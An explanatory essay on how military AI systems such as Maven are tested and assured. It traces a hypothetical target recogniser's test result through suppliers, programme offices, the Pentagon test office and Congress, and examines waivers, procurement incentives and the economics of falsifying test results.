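# Procurement corruption and the credibility of testing for military AI systems

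## What is a weapons test, and who relies on its result?

A weapons test shows how a weapon behaves under stated conditions. Armed forces run tests before they buy a weapon in quantity, to learn whether it does what its maker promised and whether ordinary troops can fight with it. Most of the people who rely on the result never attend the test. A commander in the field receives a finished system and has to trust that the testers tried it properly and reported the result truthfully.

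That trust matters more now that AI helps armed forces choose what to attack. In the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, a software platform whose main contractor is Palantir. It gathers satellite pictures, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on one map, where image-recognition software marks possible targets. The operator can then compare aircraft or missiles for the strike and order it from the same screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in total over the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that humans make every final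 decision to shoot but that AI tools can turn hours or days of work into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

Those figures measure pace, and the public knows little about how often the software was right. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The inspector general of the Department of War, as the US administration now calls the Defense Department, examined how one intelligence agency had integrated Maven, but the findings and single recommendation of the resulting report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, are secret.

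On the first day of the campaign, a US missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Klare writes that officials thought the most likely cause was human error, chiefly a failure to update intelligence maps, and that AI's role in the strike is unclear. Nearly nine months later, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards.

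### Two kinds of test

A small drone might carry a target recogniser, which is software that examines the camera picture and marks armoured vehicles in it. Engineers begin with developmental testing, which checks a system against its technical specification. They might count the vehicles the recogniser finds in 1,000 pictures, measure how long it takes, and heat the processor until it fails. In operational testing, which comes later, typical soldiers use the drone in realistic conditions, with dust on the lens, decoys in the field and farm lorries parked beside the tanks.

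*Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. Under a separate section, an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or design documents does not count as the operational test that a major weapon needs before full production.

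A recogniser can meet its specification and still fail when soldiers use it, for example by raising so many false alarms that they stop looking. Such shortfalls are common. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the Pentagon test office) oversees operational testing independently of the officials who buy weapons. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office could judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems that year and found only 4 effective. Over the previous nine years, it found 89 of 167 effective. The 2025 sample is small, and the figures cover weapons of every kind, not AI in particular.

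### What a test result can support

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing produces data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation assesses those data against stated criteria. The person who decides whether to field the system weighs that assessment alongside military need, cost and schedule, and is usually outside the test organisation.

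Everyone who relies on a weapons test hopes it will provide assurance. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. The usual way to show such grounds is an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence for it, and an argument linking the two.

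The claim might be that the recogniser, in daylight over desert, mistakes a civilian lorry for an armoured vehicle no more than once in 1,000 times. The evidence might be a trial in which it mistook none of 300 civilian lorries. The argument would be that the trial is relevant to real use because the lorries, light, drone height and software version all match what soldiers will have in the field.

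This case fails even if everyone involved is honest, because the test used too few lorries. When *n* independent trials produce no error, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 lorries that limit is one in 100, ten times the claimed rate of one in 1,000. Supporting the claim would take about 3,000 lorries without a mistake, which would mean spending more on lorries, ranges and flying hours.

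The argument can also fail on its own, for example if the supplier retrains the recogniser after the trial. The software on the drone is then no longer the test article, meaning the particular unit or software version that was tested. Richard and colleagues see the argument as the weak point for AI agents, which pursue goals and use software tools without step-by-step instructions. They write that results can satisfy every process requirement and still not justify an inference from the test to the field.

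### The path of a result

Suppose the recogniser finds 95 of 100 vehicles in a trial at the supplier's plant. That result passes through several offices before anyone decides to send the drone to war, and each office may pass on a slightly different version. In the United States, a major programme goes through developmental testing, a small initial production run, operational testing and then the decision on full-rate production, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers.

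The supplier's engineers produce the test result, and their employer wants the sale. The government commonly pays for their work through the development contract. The supplier has the fullest record of the testing, including every picture, every miss, and every run that somebody stopped and restarted. It can also easily leave parts of that record out of its report. A report of 95 out of 100 may omit two earlier runs that gave 80, or the fact that the engineers chose the pictures.

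The report goes to the programme office, the government team that buys the drone and is responsible for its cost and schedule. This office pays the supplier and arranges further developmental tests, and a late programme reflects badly on its staff. The test conditions tend to be left out at this point, so "95 of 100 in clear daylight" becomes "95 per cent" on a briefing slide. The Pentagon test office can advise on developmental testing, but the US Code bars its director from any other responsibility for it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that the Pentagon require testers to help officials draw up the plan for buying a weapon. The Pentagon agreed, but in March 2026 it was still planning the change.

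Each armed service has its own independent agency for operational testing, according to the reference site AcqNotes, and the agency's staff collect new data while soldiers operate the system. In major programmes, the supplier's employees may not help conduct the test except in jobs they would also do in combat, and contractors who helped develop the system may not set the criteria for judging it. Under the same section of the U.S. Code that sets these limits, the money for the test comes from the funds for the system being tested. Managers of a programme that has overspent therefore have a reason to want a smaller trial, although the director of the Pentagon test office must first approve the test plan and its funding.

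A test may also be well run but use a system that differs from the one to be bought. DOT&E judged an early assessment of the MQ-25A, a Navy drone, inadequate to support a decision to begin production. The prototype differed from the planned aircraft in its internal structure, fuel system and communications, and its operators flew it from a Boeing ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one meant for the fleet. Nobody from the test office had observed the flights.

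The service's results then go to the Pentagon's test office, which Congress set up in 1983. The President appoints its director with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. The office has its own line in the federal budget, a right to all the records it considers necessary, and the power to send observers. Even so, it mostly judges tests that other people ran. In fiscal year 2025, the office rated the testing behind 26 evaluations and found 16 adequate, 6 partly adequate and 4 inadequate, in some cases because the tested system did not represent the fielded one.

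The office may miss details simply because nobody has time to look. It had 173 systems on its list in September 2025, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts that year had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Military Times* that programmes on the rapid acquisition pathway, a route for quick prototyping and fielding, fall outside the office's formal mandate, and that the office relies on an outside research institute's system to store test data.

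The official who decides whether to field the drone then weighs the evaluator's judgement alongside the budget, the timetable and perhaps the demands of a war. Full-rate production of a major weapon cannot begin until the test office has reported to the Secretary and to the defence committees of Congress, but the Pentagon can put the weapon into operational use, including combat, before then. In that case, the U.S. Code requires only that the report follow as soon as practicable.

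Maven took a different route again, and was used in war before it became a formal acquisition programme. Commands were already using it when the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that change on 9 March 2026, in the second week of the Iran campaign. By September every US combatant command used it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The test office's report for fiscal 2025 has no chapter on Maven, though it may still have been tested.

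Congress is the last to receive the result, and it votes the money for all the earlier stages. Its defence committees receive the same report on each major programme that the test office sends to the Secretary, who may add comments. Congress also receives an annual summary, due by 31 January; the one for fiscal 2025 is dated March 2026. Secrecy can keep details from the public, although the office must supply an unclassified version of the annual summary. By the time it reaches Congress, a result of 95 vehicles out of 100, with a log for each, may have been reduced to the single word "effective". Field commanders are not on the statutory list of recipients for either report.

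### Five ways in which a result can mislead

A good result can hide a bad weapon for quite different reasons. The hypothetical cases below all concern the same recogniser.

| Term | What happens | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Somebody gives an official something of value in return for a decision. | The supplier pays off a test officer's mortgage, and the officer passes the recogniser. |
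| Falsification | Somebody knowingly reports a result that nobody obtained, or hides one that somebody did. | The recogniser finds 80 vehicles, and an engineer writes down 95. |
| Gaming | Somebody arranges a real test so that the system passes without the quality that the test should show. | The supplier learns which range the testers will use and trains the recogniser on pictures of it. |
| Capture | An evaluator comes to serve the interests of those under evaluation, with or without any crime. | After years beside the supplier's team, an evaluator accepts its excuse for every miss. |
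| Honest optimism | Somebody sincerely expects more of a system than the evidence supports. | A programme manager believes that a desert result will hold in snow, and skips the winter trial. |

Bribery, falsification, gaming and capture can occur together or separately. A bribe may buy a false record, but an official can also take money to pass a weapon whose test data are true, and an engineer can falsify a log just to meet a deadline. They also leave different evidence. Investigators can look for a payment in a bribery case, and for an original log that contradicts the report in a falsification case. Gaming leaves a genuine log, so investigators need to examine how the test was set up. Capture may show only as a pattern across many lenient judgements, each of which can be defended.

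The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may do nothing about another. A fraud law applies to people who knowingly deceive, but not to the programme manager who skipped the winter trial without lying about it. Someone with the authority and money to require that trial would have helped. Testers can counter gaming by using held-out test data, which are cases the developer has never seen. Capture is harder to fix from inside, since the remedy may mean changing who appoints and pays the evaluator.

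A soldier whose drone has just marked a school bus as a tank cannot tell which of the five causes is to blame. The cause may also be bad luck, such as the enemy repainting its vehicles a month after a sound and honest trial. A failure in combat is a good reason to pull the test records, but it does not by itself prove that anyone cheated.

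## What do the assurance rules for military AI require, and whom do they trust?

Armed forces have written many rules on testing AI, and some of them could have forced the programme manager to hold that winter trial. Most of the rules are orders that a defence ministry gives itself. The ministry can rewrite them, suspend them or decide that they don't cover a system, and it seldom has to tell the public.

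### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The best known of these orders is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so other governments may define these weapons differently.

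Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over either kind of weapon's use of force. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the whole weapon in realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons, as well as weapons that have been substantially modified, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the fielding decision.

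Whether those officials must approve a drone depends on its category. If a soldier chooses which of the vehicles marked by the recogniser to attack, the drone is semi-autonomous and doesn't need their approval. If the drone chooses the target itself, it needs both approvals, even though the camera, software and error rate are the same.

Maven is harder to classify. A person orders each strike, so on a plain reading it is not an autonomous weapon, even if the operator relies on it heavily. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition and new regulation.

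The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the approvals. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it had made a vague process usable without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was partly meant to let commanders and project managers know they could go ahead.

Officials sometimes make the directive sound stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser condition. A commander could arguably meet it by choosing where and when a drone searches for targets and letting the software select each one.

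The senior officials read test results from the programme office and the service's testers, along with the Pentagon test office's view if the weapon is on its list, but do no testing themselves. The deputy secretary can waive their review, though not the lawyers' review, in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the U.S. defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice need not contain any test results, and it may arrive after the weapon has been deployed in a war.

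The public learns less than the committees do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how often, if ever, the officials have refused a weapon.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to revise it and ordered a review every year. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treated the revision as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, although it may have issued one without releasing it.

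Gallego (2026), a US senator, objected to the short deadline in a letter to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the memorandum. Gallego argued that a revision that cut back reviews would endanger American troops as well as foreign civilians, and would give enemies an opening. If a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians in a host country, that country might close its bases and airspace to US forces, so an adversary would have a reason to trick the weapon into killing civilians there. Gallego cites no case in which this has happened, but identifies a way that poor testing could harm the armed forces themselves.

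### Who plans the tests and who judges them

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing but leaves most of the method to other documents. Instruction 5000.89 (November 2020), the Pentagon's general rule on test and evaluation, makes the programme office responsible for planning the tests. The Pentagon test office approves the plan for systems on its oversight list. For AI, the Pentagon has added a manual on operational testing (December 2024) and a guidebook on developmental testing (February 2025). The guidebook is only advisory, so a programme manager can depart from it.

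For major weapons, Title 10 reinforces these documents by legally requiring an operational test. AI software often reaches its users through a different acquisition process. In February 2026, the test office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 active efforts on the rapid acquisition pathway, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

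The Pentagon also has a broader policy on safe and trustworthy AI, called Responsible AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2026, a central AI office writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out with their own people and money. A 2023 strategy directs them to proceed according to "self-assessed maturity levels", among other things. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so some delegation is unavoidable. But GAO had to recommend that the AI office define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum that discusses and resolves problems with Responsible AI. Without those, the forum is a weak place to dispute a service's self-assessment.

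Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, passed by Congress, orders a cross-functional team led by the chief digital and AI officer to produce, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. The same officer also runs the office that must get AI to the troops quickly. An October 2026 notice in Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Office", apparently the same office under a new name, as responsible for putting its tools in soldiers' hands "at speed and scale".

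NSPM-11 takes precedence over all these Pentagon documents. Under its "assurance" pillar, every AI system that national security agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the conditions the system was designed for. Read strictly, this means the desert recogniser would have to work in snow. But the memorandum sets no pass mark. It orders standard methods for testing AI within 120 days (by 3 October 2026), and an AI test range if the money is available.

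The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance, which had required agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses the passages on constitutional rights and privacy as lip service. The memorandum's final clause, which is standard in presidential orders, bars anyone outside the government from suing to enforce its promises. This leaves the officials who promised testing to enforce that promise themselves.

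### Britain, NATO and the international texts

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a rulebook called JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part dates from November 2024. The ministry's main organisations must each have a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess the ethical and safety risks of their systems, and more serious risks need higher-level approval, up to ministers. The rules bind staff, but the ministry can change them without asking Parliament.

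NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, reliability, calls for testing and assurance within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life. Each member applies the principles to its own weapons, and the alliance has no inspectors who could stop a member from fielding a weapon.

Legal reviews of new weapons have a firmer basis in law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, obliges a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol and conducts reviews as a matter of policy. For the recogniser, the lawyer's answer depends partly on how often the system mistakes a civilian lorry for an armoured vehicle, and the lawyer has to take that figure from the people who tested it. An honest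 legal review can therefore accept a test result that is false or based on too little testing. The state reviews its own weapon, and the protocol does not oblige it to publish the outcome.

Diplomatic texts on military AI also call for testing, but they don't appoint anyone to check it. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" but has no legal force. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a call to action in The Hague in 2023, a blueprint in Seoul in 2024 and a further declaration in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

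| Rule | Who produces the evidence? | Who checks it? | Who can refuse fielding? | Is it law, or can someone waive it? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Supplier, programme office, service testers | Senior officials and their working group; the Pentagon test office for systems on its list | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, for most autonomous weapons | Policy; the deputy secretary can waive senior review in urgent need | The 2023 text, but no reviews of particular weapons |
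| Instruction 5000.89 and AI testing guidance | Supplier, programme office, service testers | Service officials; the Pentagon test office for systems on its list | The official who decides on production or fielding | Mostly policy; Title 10 makes some operational testing a legal duty | The guidance and the test office's annual summary |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026 (sections 1061 and 1533) | The Pentagon's own organisations | A team under the chief AI officer; Congress receives notice of waivers | Nobody under these sections | Law | The act; waiver notices go to committees |
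| NSPM-11 | Agencies and their suppliers | Agency heads; White House officials review the test methods | Agency heads | Presidential policy, which outsiders cannot enforce | The memorandum, but not its classified annex |
| JSP 936 | Project teams and suppliers | Officials inside the ministry | Senior officials, or ministers for the gravest risks | Ministry policy | The rulebook; no general duty to publish results |
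| NATO principles | Each member state | The same state | The same state | Political commitment | The principles |
| Legal reviews | Developers and testers | The government's own lawyers | The government, on its lawyers' advice | Treaty law for parties to the protocol; policy in the United States | Very little on particular weapons |
| Political Declaration | Each endorsing state | The same state | The same state | Not binding | The text and the list of endorsers |
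| REAIM texts | Each endorsing state | The same state | The same state | Not binding | The texts and the lists of endorsers |

In nearly every row of the table, the same government produces the evidence, checks it and acts on it. The check can still be useful, because officials inside a government can have separate careers, budgets and loyalties. The Pentagon test office is the clearest attempt to create that separation by law. Most of the other rules rely on people who answer to the same minister as the buyers.

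### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January, Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders a memorandum meant to speed up all of this, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It launches seven "pace-setting projects" and tells every part of the armed forces to become "AI-first". The projects report monthly to the deputy secretary and to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael.

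Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, alongside data sharing, security authorisations, contracting and hiring. The under secretary is to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The Board can escalate anything it cannot waive for immediate resolution. Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" in a speech at SpaceX, as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

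The strategy lets the Board waive only "non-statutory" requirements. The Board cannot cancel the operational test that Title 10 requires for a major weapon, or excuse the Pentagon from telling Congress about a waiver under Directive 3000.09, because statutes impose both duties. On the strategy's wording, it could waive requirements in Instruction 5000.89, the AI manual, the Responsible AI policy and Directive 3000.09 itself, since none of these is a statute. A lawyer might object that Directive 3000.09 reserves the power to waive its requirements for the deputy secretary. The Pentagon might also argue that it need not notify Congress of the Board's waivers, because the duty covers waivers "under" the directive and the Board acts under the strategy. Neither question has a public answer.

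If the Board waives a trial, the evidence from it is never produced, though nobody has broken the law or falsified or hidden a result. The strategy does not require the Board to publish a list of what it waives, so people who later rely on the system may not know that a trial is missing.

Hegseth also directs the AI office to arrange with suppliers that the latest AI models can go into use within 30 days of their public release. This is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The strategy does not specify how much testing must be done in that time. To complete the 3,000 faultless trials needed to support a claim of one error in 1,000, testers would have to run 100 a day, then start again with the next model. A computer could run that many trials in an afternoon for a model that sorts supply records, but for a model that helps to choose targets, somebody has to assemble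 3,000 realistic cases and know the right answer to each.

The strategy justifies this pace by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means the match between what an AI system does and what its users intend. There is a serious case for Hegseth's view. If a model's maker replaces it every few months, the version tested in a year-long trial will be obsolete by the time the trial ends. Troops who face a better-equipped enemy can also die because a useful tool came late, and test reports don't include those deaths. Instead of long trials, the strategy proposes putting tools in operators' hands, gathering their feedback within days and sending out corrections.

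The complaint about delay has some support outside the Pentagon's leadership. GAO noted in December 2025 that weapons programmes had named problems found during testing as one cause of delays. But GAO's remedy is to involve testers earlier, which saves time by testing sooner rather than by dropping a requirement, as a waiver does.

User feedback also misses some errors. A soldier will notice when the recogniser marks a lorry as a tank, but not when it misses a tank hidden under trees. The strategy requires the AI office to measure usage and effect on the mission, and future funding will depend mainly on those measures. High usage shows that soldiers open the program, but they may do so because they were ordered to. Hegseth also does not estimate either of the two risks. Without tests, nobody can quantify the risk that the system fails, so the comparison remains a judgement. According to GAO,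 the Pentagon's 2022 policy treated trust in AI as a way to speed up its adoption.

Suppliers have less room to refuse military uses of their AI. The strategy requires new contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 then ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. Commanders have good reason to want this, because a supplier that can switch off a system during a battle is a danger. But the supplier is also likely to know the most about where its model fails, and under these terms it can only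 warn the customer, not withhold the model.

Congress could take some testing rules out of the Board's control by making them law. In June, NOTUS reported on a defence bill that would write parts of Directive 3000.09 into law. In July, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but they did not yet bind the Pentagon because a panel's approval does not make them law.

### One promise, followed to the people who must keep it

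Agent Network, one of the seven pace-setting projects, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Such an agent might read intelligence reports, propose targets and match each one to an aircraft. The testing promise in NSPM-11 covers every AI system in the national security agencies, including Agent Network. The promise is for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation, to assure reliability and other qualities. The sentence containing it does not name who will take those measures.

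The rigor of the testing depends on a standard. Under the memorandum, the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, must draft it with the Director of National Intelligence. The President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director then review the draft. The standard is to be published only "where appropriate", so a supplier might have to meet a standard that outsiders cannot read.

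The project's leader, its sponsoring organisation and the companies that supply the models are responsible for the tests. The January strategy names no independent tester for the project. It requires the military users who will take over each project to give a first demonstration within six months of the memorandum, which for Agent Network meant by 9 July 2026. A demonstration can show that an agent is able to plan a strike, but not how often its plans are wrong. Agents also pose their own technical difficulties, because one early mistake can spread through a long series of actions.

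The AI office is the natural candidate to judge the results. Officials told GAO that its Responsible AI division was responsible for building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", and also for streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. The AI office also ranks projects by speed and impact. Since August 2025 it has answered to Michael, the under secretary who receives Agent Network's monthly progress reports and whose office houses the Barrier Removal Board. An evaluator who wanted three more months of trials would have to ask for them inside an organisation that treats delay as a failure. This conflict of duties would exist even if everyone involved were honest.

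The Pentagon test office could assess Agent Network from outside that chain if it placed the project on its oversight list. Title 10 would require an operational test only if the project became a major weapons programme. Whether Directive 3000.09 requires senior review depends on what the agents do. If they recommend targets and a person selects one, the system is probably not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definitions. If an agent selects and attacks a target without further human action, the review should apply unless the deputy secretary, who also receives the monthly progress reports, waives it.

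Military AI systems have to stay reliable after their first approval. A new model becomes available every few months, and there is a 30-day target for putting it into use, so somebody must decide whether each replacement needs a full trial, a short check or no testing. The strategy makes the AI office responsible for arranging fast updates but doesn't give anyone the job of stopping one.

The officer who acts on an agent's advice is at the end of this chain. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". Neither NSPM-11 nor the January strategy requires anyone to show that operator the test results.

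## Who gains when a weapon passes its test?

Nearly everyone who handles a test result before it reaches that operator benefits if the weapon passes. Few of them stand to make money, and most want soldiers to have a good weapon. But a failed trial hurts them this year, while a failure in combat may come long after they have moved to other jobs.

### Who is waiting for a pass

The supplier has the most obvious interest in a pass. A development contract can release a payment when the weapon reaches a milestone such as a successful trial, and the much larger production contract comes later. These payments don't always reward what the buyer wants. The F-35 fighter programme paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to improve on-time delivery, but they could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee, according to a GAO finding quoted in The Cipher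 Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster*. Those fees were for delivery, but a payment for passing a trial has the same weakness if the contract doesn't specify how hard the trial must be.

A large supplier that loses one competition can survive on its other contracts, but a young defence technology firm may have a single product and investors who value the firm on the hope of a first big order. One bad trial can deter investors from the next funding round, even if the engineers could fix the fault in a month. Investors rarely see the test range or the logs, so they too rely on the headline figure. Founders can feel pressure to produce a good figure even if no investor asks anyone to cheat.

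The programme manager has a budget to protect. A military manager usually holds the post for only a few years, so one who postpones a hard trial may leave any problems it would have exposed to a successor. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) described a "penalty environment" in which a failed test made a programme look less attractive and exposed it to funding cuts. Managers therefore had reason to postpone difficult tests and limit open discussion of the results. Successful commercial firms, by contrast, fixed their main design problems before production, when doing so was still cheap.

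The Air Force's hypersonic cruise missile, HACM, faces the same pressure. The Air Force cut the test programme from seven flights to five, and officials told GAO that there was still "effectively zero margin left in the schedule", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The programme regards at least the first three flights as critical to the decision on whether to buy the missile in fiscal 2027. Whoever analyses the third flight will know that the decision depends on it, though none of this is evidence of wrongdoing.

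The armed service that asked for the weapon has its reputation at stake. The Marine Corps fought for years for the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. Time magazine called it the keystone of the Marines' future and recalled that Dick Cheney, as defence secretary, had wanted to cancel it because of its cost. A service that has defended an aircraft against the defence secretary will find it hard to report that the aircraft doesn't work.

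Legislators want to protect the jobs that a weapon brings to their districts. Work on the V-22 supported 15,000 jobs in 43 states, with perhaps 23,000 to come at full production, according to Defense and the National Interest, a website critical of buying weapons before testing them. Congressman Curt Weldon had one of the three V-22 factories in his district. He also chaired the House Military Readiness Subcommittee, which examined the need for the aircraft in May 2001 (*Fiscal Year 2002 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2001). The hearing's witnesses included the widow of a V-22 pilot. Weldon publicly blamed the aircraft's crashes on the contractor's quality control, according to Cole (2001) in *Air Transportation*, but a legislator can demand better workmanship and still want the factory to stay open.

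### A market with one main customer

A military drone's supplier has to satisfy one government, whereas a car maker that lies about its brakes has to fool millions of drivers, as well as insurers, journalists and rival firms that can buy the car and take it apart. Rivals can't buy the drone, secrecy keeps journalists away from its trials, and years may pass before anyone uses it against a real enemy.

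Many governments also reveal little about what they buy. Transparency International Defence & Security's *Governance First* found that at least 19 of the 40 largest military spenders publish no spending data, only highly aggregated figures, or superficial explanations. At least 18 of the 40 largest arms importers make less than 30 per cent of their defence purchases through open competition. The underlying assessments date from 2020 and do not cover testing. Still, governments that withhold spending data are unlikely to publish the error rates of their weapons.

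As a single buyer, the Pentagon could in principle refuse to pay for any weapon it hadn't tested thoroughly, and it plans to invest more than $2.4 trillion in its costliest weapons, according to GAO. It has less power once it depends on one supplier. The Cipher Brief cites a 2025 GAO finding that the Pentagon lacked the data rights it needed to run software diagnostics on the F-35. A buyer without those rights has to rely on the supplier to identify faults in its own product.

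A buyer also finds it hard to punish a supplier it needs. In the 1990s the Air Force wanted two suppliers of rocket launches, so that it would not depend on one. The US government alleged that Boeing had obtained more than 22,000 pages of documents from its rival, Lockheed Martin, before winning 19 of the first 28 launches in October 1998. The Air Force suspended three Boeing units from government contracts for 20 months and redistributed the launches "at great expense", according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006). But with only two suppliers, the Air Force could hardly do without one for long. When the case ended, its under secretary, Ron Sega, called Boeing "a competent and capable contractor" and looked forward to working with it.

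### When falsification pays

The economics of crime offers a simple way to combine these pressures. Let *G* be what a supplier gains from a false test result, *p* the chance that somebody detects and proves the falsification, and *S* the full sanction, including repayments, penalties and lost business. Falsification pays when

*G* > *p* × *S*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a false result would earn the recogniser's supplier $200 million and that the sanction if caught would be $900 million. Cheating is then profitable on average unless the chance of detection exceeds about 22 per cent (200 divided by 900). The expected sanction is $90 million if the chance of detection is 10 per cent, but at 30 per cent it rises to $270 million, which is more than the supplier would gain by cheating.

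Delay weakens the sanction, and nearly eight years passed between Boeing's launch contracts and its settlement. If the hypothetical $900 million is paid eight years late and money earns 7 per cent a year, it is worth about $524 million at the time of the decision, and the threshold rises to 38 per cent. A small firm may also be unable to pay. If its owners have already withdrawn the profit and left only $150 million in the company, the most they can lose through it is less than they gained, even if detection is certain.

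The formula treats the supplier as one person, but an engineer who changes a log doesn't receive $200 million. The engineer may gain only relief from a deadline, while risking a career and perhaps prison. The executive who set the deadline may collect a bonus without ever hearing about the log. A company can therefore profit from a falsified result that no executive chose, and a fine paid by its shareholders may not deter the engineer. Many engineers would refuse to falsify anything, whatever they were offered, so the condition measures the temptation to cheat but doesn't predict how often people will.

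Gaming a test often breaks no law, so *S* in the formula is zero, and any gain then makes it worthwhile, however likely detection is. The V-22's managers reduced one set of flight-control tests from 103 conditions to 49 to save money and time, and their crews flew only 33. Before the operational test, the programme sought 21 waivers, including some for flight in icing conditions and air combat manoeuvres. Revised plans cut the critical questions about the aircraft's effectiveness from seven to four, and a revised requirement lengthened its permitted short take-off from 500 feet to 3,000. GAO found all of this in official documents and interviews.

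GAO attributed the missing flight tests to cost and schedule, not to a wish to deceive, so they may reflect optimism as much as gaming. But the original plan would have tested the V-22 at various rates of descent, where it could suddenly lose control. In April 2000 a V-22 descended too quickly and crashed in Arizona, killing 19 Marines, though nobody can know whether the missing tests would have saved them.

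### Putting a price on a false result

The False Claims Act is the main American law against overcharging or deceiving the government as a customer. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The hypothetical $900 million sanction could therefore be triple a loss of $300 million.

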